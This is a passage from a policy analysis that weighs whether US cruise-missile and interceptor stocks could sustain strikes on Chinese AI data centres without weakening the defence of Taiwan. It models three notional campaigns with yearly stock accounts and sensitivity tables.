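If the strikes came years before a Taiwan war, the United States would have time to replace the missiles. The notional first salvo in the section on launchers used 680 Tomahawks and 640 JASSM-ERs. At about 450 a year, factories would need roughly 17 months to replace the JASSM-ERs. Replacing the Tomahawks would take much longer, because few new ones will arrive before 2030.

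This suggests that a planner should use Tomahawks first. A small wave of 375 Tomahawks would leave every JASSM-ER available for Taiwan, along with over 1,700 Tomahawks, far more than the players fired in the games. A larger wave would need JASSM-ERs as well, partly because the Navy can't bring all its Tomahawks within range at once.

China would choose when to invade Taiwan, so an American president could not know, on the day of the strike, whether the next war was five years away or five months. Even a delay of several years would help only if follow-up strikes didn't use the new missiles as they arrived.

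### Strikes that start a Taiwan war

China might respond to an attack on its territory by attacking Taiwan, or the American bases from which the United States would defend it. After the notional salvo, only 160 to 560 JASSM-ERs would be left for the resulting war, in which Jones expects the United States to use thousands in the first week. The destroyers would have empty Tomahawk cells, and many would be on their way to port.

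Strikes on AI facilities would not use LRASMs, which helps a good deal. But the players used up the LRASM stock within a week, and after that JASSM-ERs were the main long-range missiles the bombers had left. The same bombers carry both missiles, so those returning from a strike on AI facilities would need about three days before they could attack ships.

The United States might have some time to recover. In the games, China has 30 days to mobilise before an invasion, and a surprise American strike would probably catch it unprepared to cross the strait. Some ships could reload in that time. But China could bombard American bases much sooner, so the nearest ports might be damaged by the time the ships arrived.

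Access to bases in Japan could be a bigger problem for the United States than the number of missiles it has. Cancian and colleagues found that the United States must be able to fight from those bases to defeat an invasion of Taiwan. Japan has a clear interest in helping Taiwan resist an invasion, but it might be much less willing to join a war that began with an American attack on Chinese data centres.

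### Strikes during a Taiwan war

During a Taiwan war, a strike on AI facilities would add less to the risk of escalation, especially if American forces were already hitting targets on the mainland. Some air defences might also be damaged by then.

But during an invasion of Taiwan, each missile would be most valuable elsewhere. A JASSM-ER fired at a data centre could not be fired at a port or airfield supporting the invasion, and the benefit of hitting the data centre would come months or years later, if at all. Similarly, submarines in position to fire Tomahawks at the mainland could be sinking the invasion fleet instead. A data centre that China was using to run the war might be an exception, but that work could probably move to other computers more easily than a large training run could.

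The ships' Tomahawks would be the easiest to spare, because most of the ships would be out of range of the fighting for the first few weeks. Those ships would also be too far away to strike AI facilities during that time. They might be able to launch a wave of strikes late in the war, if enough of them survived and Taiwan no longer needed their missiles.

### Why an attacker needs interceptors

China could retaliate for a strike on AI facilities by firing ballistic and cruise missiles at the bases that the United States needs for further waves, and allied governments would want protection for their cities too. An offensive plan therefore needs interceptors as well as strike missiles. Estimates of how many Patriot and THAAD interceptors are left vary:

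| Source | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, before the Iran war | About 2,200 | 452 |
| CSIS, July 2026 | Fewer than 827 | Fewer than 278 |
| JINSA, July 2026 | 1,100 | 184 |
| Heritage Foundation, August 2026 | 1,500 | 200 |
| CSIS, November 2026, calculated from the shares used | About 730 | About 225 |
| Heritage's minimum for a war with China | 7,082 | 1,394 |

People familiar with the Pentagon's own data told Winkie and Cohen that the July figures from CSIS were close to the internal ones, which makes CSIS the best source for these stocks. The Heritage Foundation's minimum is less certain. Heritage multiplies the number of Chinese missiles of each type by the interceptors needed per missile, then adds 30 per cent for mistakes and imperfect information. For THAAD, two interceptors for each of 1,300 medium-range missiles and three for each of 550 longer-range missiles come to 4,250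 interceptors, or 5,525 with the extra 30 per cent.

This assumes that China fires all its missiles and the United States tries to intercept every one. The much lower minimum in the table allows for missiles that fail or stay in reserve, help from the Navy's interceptors, fewer shots at each missile, and American attacks on Chinese launchers. Even if that minimum is three times too high, the United States has too few interceptors of both types.

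The first four days of the Iran war provide a simpler check. American and allied forces fired about 1,738 interceptors at 565 ballistic missiles and 57 cruise missiles, or 2.8 per missile. At that rate, the 955 Patriot and THAAD interceptors left in November would be enough for about 340 missiles, an eighth of the 2,750 ballistic missiles that China has by Heritage's count. This estimate leaves out the Navy's interceptors, but it also assumes that every Patriot and THAAD interceptor is in the Pacific.

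The demand for interceptors then eased, mostly because American and Israeli strikes had left Iran with fewer working launchers. Strikes on AI data centres would not reduce the number of missiles China could fire back, so the United States would have to absorb the retaliation or fire more long-range missiles at Chinese launchers. Heritage wants the government to authorise strikes on launchers in advance, contrary to the advice from the CSIS games, and assumes that they could halve the demand for interceptors. These strikes would also hit the mainland, and would probably use many of the same JASSM-ERs.

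A shortage of interceptors may already have stopped one American attack. In July General Dan Caine, the country's senior military officer, brought up the dwindling stocks at a meeting where Trump was considering a major escalation against Iran. Trump then announced a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) relays a report that the shortage had persuaded him to pause, though Winkie and Cohen say that his advisers raised other drawbacks. If the shortage affected a decision about Iran, it should affect one about China much more.

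Commanders can make the remaining interceptors last longer by letting some missiles fall on empty parts of bases, as they have reportedly done with Iranian missiles in the Middle East. This might make a single wave tolerable, but it would help much less in a campaign that lasted for years, because China could retaliate after every wave.

### Iran, Korea and Russia

The most immediate competing claim on the missiles is another war with Iran, which Trump was considering when CSIS published its November update. Repeating the first 39 days would use another 1,000 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSM-ERs, leaving about 1,100 Tomahawks and 100 JASSM-ERs. A new campaign would probably use fewer, because Iran's air defences have already suffered heavy damage. CSIS judges that there are enough munitions for Iran, but there may not be enough for a strike on China afterwards.

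North Korea and Russia matter more for interceptor stocks, although American war plans for both also rely on long-range strike missiles. Mark Cancian told CNN that further fighting with Iran could leave stocks too low for a war with China "or even North Korea". The Army has only eight THAAD batteries, divided between the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific, and Iran damaged at least one of the radars they depend on. In Europe, officials say stocks of interceptors and precision strike weapons are low. Ukraine needs Patriots against Russia, and Ynet reports that the United States also has to support 17 other countries that use the system.

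The total requirement is somewhere between the largest single war plan and the sum of all of them, because one missile can be in reserve for Taiwan, Korea and Europe at once if the wars would not happen at the same time. The requirement moves towards the sum when one war makes another more likely. An American attack on China could well do that, since Russia or North Korea might see an opportunity.

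A second war would also take launchers. The slides for the House committee show 136 ships reaching the western Pacific over five weeks if nothing is happening elsewhere, but only 110 if the Navy has to send forces to Europe and the Middle East.

### Would the strikes invite a war over Taiwan?

The argument against using the war reserve against data centres is that the reserve helps deter China from invading Taiwan. China is less likely to invade if it expects American missiles to sink its fleet. If strikes on data centres use up those missiles, an invasion looks more likely to succeed, so the strikes could lead to one. The Washington Examiner's *US tempts China by exhausting air defense munitions in Iran war* (2026), an opinion article, makes the same argument about the interceptors used against Iran.

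The Iran war is a partial test of this, because China could follow the fall in American missile stocks in the press. China had not invaded Taiwan by late November. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between American stocks and a Chinese attack, because nine months is a short time to prepare an invasion and China may not have been close to one.

There are other reasons why a smaller stockpile might not lead to war. In the games, the defence also depended on submarines, LRASM and Taiwan's own army. A strike on data centres would take up the submarines' time but wouldn't deplete any of these. CSIS suggests that the skill American forces showed in Iran and Venezuela may deter China until the stocks recover, since China last fought a war in 1979 and did badly.

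But these points are about opportunity, and an attack on China would also change its motives. Firing missiles at Iran gave China no new reason to fight the United States, but destroying China's data centres would give it a strong one, just after the United States had used the missiles needed to defend Taiwan. The argument therefore seems considerably stronger for strikes on AI facilities than for the Iran war.

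### Would an AI lead matter more than Taiwan?

A supporter of the strikes could accept all this and reply that if superintelligence would give China lasting dominance over every other country, preventing that is worth a greater risk of losing Taiwan. This argument follows from the fears behind *Superintelligence Strategy*, although the paper's aim is to deter a race, not to weigh that goal against defending Taiwan.

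The claim can be made more exact. Let *a* be the amount by which the strikes reduce the chance of a decisive Chinese lead, and *b* the amount by which they raise the chance of losing Taiwan. Let *r* be how many times worse the Chinese lead would be than the loss of Taiwan. Considering only these two outcomes, the strikes are worthwhile if:

*a* × *r* > *b*

Suppose the strikes raise the chance of losing Taiwan by 10 percentage points. If they reduce the chance of a decisive Chinese lead by 2 points, they are worthwhile only if that lead would be more than five times as bad as losing Taiwan. If they reduce it by 20 points, the lead would only have to be more than half as bad. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that the argument depends as much on whether the strikes would work as on how bad a Chinese lead would be.

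*a* is probably small for a single wave of strikes, which would delay China by a year or less under the published model. China also starts with much less computing capacity than the United States. A year could still decide a very close race, so *a* would be larger if China were about to succeed and the United States could make good use of the time. It would be smaller if China had already trained the system, or if Stokes is right to doubt that building AGI first brings dominance.

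The two stakes are also connected, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies depend on. A war over the island could damage the American programme at least as badly as the strikes damaged the Chinese one, so someone who cares only about the AI race still has a strong reason to defend Taiwan. The formula leaves out the harm from a war between two nuclear powers, which could be greater than either of the other losses.

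### Would JASSM recover soon enough?

A more modest reply is that the United States can strike now and still rebuild the reserve before China is ready to invade. This argument is strongest for JASSM, whose stock should recover from the Iran war by mid-2028, or sooner if Park is right.

Firing another 640 JASSM-ERs at AI facilities would postpone the 2028 date by about 16 months, to late 2029. The Tomahawk stock would not recover until after 2030, even with the expanded contract. Restoring prewar levels would not be enough, because they were already too low for a war with China. Cancian told Cohen and Bertrand that the United States would need one to four years to replenish its stocks and "several years after that" to expand them as far as necessary.

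So the reply works reasonably well for one small wave, mostly of Tomahawks, if no war comes for several years, but not for a suppression campaign with a follow-up wave every six months to two years. Around 550 new missiles a year are too few to both restore the reserve and strike the rebuilt sites.

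## Three campaigns worked through in numbers

The estimates of stocks, missile use and deliveries fit into one yearly account:

missiles at the end of the year = missiles at its start + deliveries − missiles fired

A campaign is sustainable while the remaining stock stays above the war reserve. Below that level, commanders have to stop or take missiles that another war plan depends on. If the government keeps no reserve, the campaign fails only when it needs more missiles than are left.

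The account can test three campaigns, all of them starting in early 2027 and aimed at unnamed sites:

- **Campaign A:** one wave against 30 sites.
- **Campaign B:** a wave against 30 sites every six months until the end of 2030, or eight waves in all.
- **Campaign C:** the same first wave as in A, followed by strikes on two new sites a month, or 24 a year.

### The inputs

| Input | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
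|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs at the start of 2027 | 4,700 | 3,300 | 2,400 |
| Deliveries in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 | 1,150, 1,000, 1,150, 1,300 | 550, 550, 550, 1,100 | 475, 475, 475, 425 |
| Missiles launched at each site | 12.5 | 38 | 80 |
| War reserve, where there is one | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The middle estimate for launches uses the midpoints of the earlier ranges, 25 hits per site and a *q* of 0.65. This gives about 38 missiles per site, which happens to match the average of the five past strikes. At that rate, 30 sites require about 1,150 missiles and 24 sites require about 920.

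The reserve consists of 400 Tomahawks, the number players fired in the Taiwan games, and 1,200 JASSM-ERs, the best estimate of how many remain. It could easily be larger, since the players fired about 4,000 JASSMs. Brookings argues that munitions stocks have "no clearly demonstrable minimum" and that the Pentagon's official requirements are only rough estimates. So 1,600 missiles is a reasonable line to test against, but not a real threshold.

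In April, Cohen and Bertrand reported similar estimates of missile use, citing people familiar with internal Pentagon assessments, which gives the middle opening stock some support. All three opening stocks leave out missiles delivered since the Iran war began, perhaps 570 by the end of 2026. They also count missiles that are broken or being upgraded, and subtracting those would partly offset the deliveries.

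### The results

In the middle case, the account for campaign C runs as follows:

- 2027: 3,300 + 550 − 1,150 − 920 = 1,780
- 2028: 1,780 + 550 − 920 = 1,410
- 2029: 1,410 + 550 − 920 = 1,040
- 2030: 1,040 + 1,100 − 920 = 1,220

The stock never reaches zero, but it falls below the reserve in 2028. The same arithmetic gives the other results. Each row stops once the balance is negative.

| Campaign and case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Fails with no reserve | Fails with reserve |
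|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 5,475 | 6,475 | 7,625 | 8,925 | No | No |
| A, middle | 2,700 | 3,250 | 3,800 | 4,900 | No | No |
| A, unfavourable | 475 | 950 | 1,425 | 1,850 | No | 2027 |
| B, favourable | 5,100 | 5,350 | 5,750 | 6,300 | No | No |
| B, middle | 1,550 | −200 | | | 2028 | 2027 |
| B, unfavourable | −1,925 | | | | 2027 | 2027 |
| C, favourable | 5,175 | 5,875 | 6,725 | 7,725 | No | No |
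| C, middle | 1,780 | 1,410 | 1,040 | 1,220 | No | 2028 |
| C, unfavourable | −1,445 | | | | 2027 | 2027 |

The favourable and unfavourable cases are extremes because each assumes that every input errs in the same direction. Combining inputs from the two cases shows that missile use matters more than supply. With the poorest supply and the lightest use, campaign B never runs out of missiles, although its stockpile drops below the reserve in 2029. With the best supply and the heaviest use, it runs out in 2028.

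The account also records the stock only once a year, so it doesn't show the low point just after a wave. In the middle case of campaign A, for example, the stock falls to 2,150 before any of the year's deliveries arrive.

The US stockpile could sustain **Campaign A** in most cases. The exception is a wave of 2,400 missiles from a stock of 2,400, which would leave none until new missiles arrive and keep the stock below the reserve until 2030. The same wave from the middle stock would leave 900. At 550 deliveries a year, the United States could fire 2,400 missiles and still keep its reserve if it waited until about the spring of 2028. But China would be adding sites in the meantime, so the wave would probably have to be larger.

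**Campaign B** is the hardest to sustain. In the middle case it uses 2,300 missiles a year, more than four times as many as are delivered, and the fourth wave can't be completed. In 2027 the stock falls 50 missiles below the reserve, too small a margin to mean much, but the stock runs out a year later.

A more robust test of campaign B is the largest wave size that supply can sustain. Middle supply can sustain eight waves of up to about 750 missiles each, or 25 per site. Keeping the reserve lowers this limit to about 555 missiles, or 18 per site. For comparison, the United States launched more than 24 Tomahawks at Isfahan, apparently without facing defensive fire.

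Campaign B may also involve more strikes than an attacker would need. If China added 800,000 H100-equivalents a year and spread them across 60 rebuilt sites, each site would hold only about 13,000. The campaign makes more sense for an attacker that can't tell which sites are working again and therefore hits all 30 every time. Better intelligence would let the attacker skip the sites that aren't working and save many missiles.

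**Campaign C** is the least clear-cut of the three. If deliveries stayed at 550 a year, the formula from the first section gives a duration of (3,300 − 1,150) / (920 − 550), or 5.8 years. Setting aside 1,600 missiles cuts this to a year and a half, so the choice of reserve matters more here than most of the technical inputs. By 2030, deliveries of 1,100 a year would exceed the 920 missiles fired, and the campaign could in principle continue indefinitely, provided that Congress had paid for the full Tomahawk order on time and kept buying at that rate.

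### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table shows the year in which campaign C fails for each change to a single input in its middle case.

| Input changed | Fails with no reserve | Fails with reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2028 |
| 10 hits per site instead of 25 | No | No |
| 40 hits per site | 2028 | 2027 |
| *q* of 0.8 instead of 0.65 | No | No |
| *q* of 0.5 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 12 new sites a year instead of 24 | No | No |
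| 48 new sites a year | 2028 | 2027 |
| Favourable deliveries | No | No |
| Unfavourable deliveries | No | 2028 |
| Opening stock of 4,700 | No | No |
| Opening stock of 2,400 | No | 2027 |

Hits per site, the share of missiles that arrive, and the number of new sites can each exhaust the stockpile if they turn out badly, but deliveries and the opening stock can't, at least before 2031. Any one of the five can keep the stock above the reserve if it turns out well. Adding the about 570 missiles due in 2026 would leave the stock almost exactly at the reserve at the end of 2029.

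The range for *q* may be too narrow. If *q* were 0.3, which is possible against alert Chinese defences, the first year of campaign C would take 4,500 missiles and the stockpile would run out in 2027.

Deliveries are less likely to go well than the table might suggest, because few missiles ordered now will arrive before 2030. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told lawmakers in April that producers would need one to two years to scale up and that "it won't be soon enough," as quoted in Fox News' *US blockade slashes Iran revenue by millions daily as economic pressure builds*.

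Low-cost cruise missiles are the most likely source of a surprise. According to CSIS, the Air Force plans to request more than 5,000 for delivery in 2028. If each carried a 100-pound warhead, 5,000 would match the total warhead weight of 500 JASSMs. Counted as 500 JASSMs, they would keep campaign C above its reserve in 2028, and another batch of the same size would do so in 2029. But Stars and Stripes (2026) quoted CSIS in July as saying that the cheaper versions were "not yet in production", and comparing by warhead weight favors the cheaper missiles.

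Varying one input at a time also can't show that the number of sites and the hits each one needs are connected. If China added 800,000 H100-equivalents in a year, spread evenly across 24 new sites, each site would hold about 33,000.

If China instead rebuilt in sites of 100,000, it would build only eight a year. Even at 80 missiles per site, striking them all would take 640 missiles a year, and with the middle first wave the stock would stay above the reserve throughout. The stockpile could therefore sustain repeated strikes on large new campuses. Repeated strikes become hard to sustain when there are many sites and each still takes a substantial salvo.

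None of these totals includes missiles fired at air defences. Suppose each monthly strike in campaign C needed 50 such missiles, an invented figure. That would add 600 missiles a year, and the stockpile would run out in 2029 even if none were held in reserve. Hitting 12 sites every six months instead would add only 100 a year, and the stockpile would last through 2030, though new sites could then run for up to six months before being hit.

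### Why counting the two missiles together flatters the result

The account treats the Tomahawk and the JASSM-ER as interchangeable, but they have different launchers and ranges, so some sites may be within reach of only one of them.

The middle case of campaign C looks much worse if the attacker can use only one type. Of the 550 missiles delivered each year before 2030, about 100 are Tomahawks and 450 are JASSM-ERs. If every site required Tomahawks, the account would be:

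- 2027: 2,100 + 100 − 2,070 = 130
- 2028: 130 + 100 − 920 = −690

A campaign that appears to last through 2030 would fail in 2028, with about 2,100 JASSM-ERs still unused at the end of that year. If every site required JASSM-ERs, the campaign would fail in 2027.

The reserve has the same problem. If the attacker fired equal numbers of the two types, it would have 1,165 Tomahawks and 615 JASSM-ERs left at the end of 2027. The total of 1,780 is above the reserve of 1,600, but the Taiwan plan depends on 1,200 JASSM-ERs, and the attacker would have only about half of those. To keep both parts of the reserve intact that year, between 1,620 and 1,800 of the 2,070 missiles fired would have to be Tomahawks. The notional force described earlier fires 680 Tomahawks in a full salvo, so its ships and submarines would have to reload at least twice.

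### Common errors

Four mistakes can make a campaign look more sustainable than it is. The middle case of campaign B, which runs out of munitions in 2028, shows how much the first two matter.

- Reading capacity as deliveries. If the planned 1,000 Tomahawks a year entered the account from 2027, along with 450 JASSM-ERs, campaign B would appear to last until 2030. Park does plot a line for the fastest possible recovery, but it assumes that factories reach their goals, then produce at that level, and deliver everything to American forces. He warns that capacity "does not equate to actual production". A related slip is to treat a schedule as a record of what arrived. Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war* says that the United States "received 207 deliveries" of the Tomahawk in 2026, whereas CSIS describes its figures for the year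 as expected deliveries.

- Reading a total as usable missiles. About 3,300 JASSMs of both versions remain, and adding them all to the Tomahawks gives an opening stock of 5,400. Campaign B would again seem to last until 2030, but 2,100 of those missiles are baseline JASSMs with too little range for most of the work. Missiles in the wrong region are no use either until someone moves them.

- Counting a site as a single building. The published delay model expects several dozen targets, and its author warns that each one may contain several data halls that an attacker would have to hit separately. At the rate used on Barzeh, 30 campuses of eight buildings would take about 4,500 missiles, more than the whole middle stock.

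- Assuming that the defender won't adapt. Homeland Security News Wire attributes Iran's resilience partly to dispersed infrastructure and an ability to restore some missile production under attack. China has far more industry to do this with, and months between strikes in which to do it. If it opened three sites a month instead of two, and better defences cut *q* to 0.5 for the follow-up strikes, campaign C would use 1,800 missiles a year after the first wave. Even with no reserve, it would run out in 2028.
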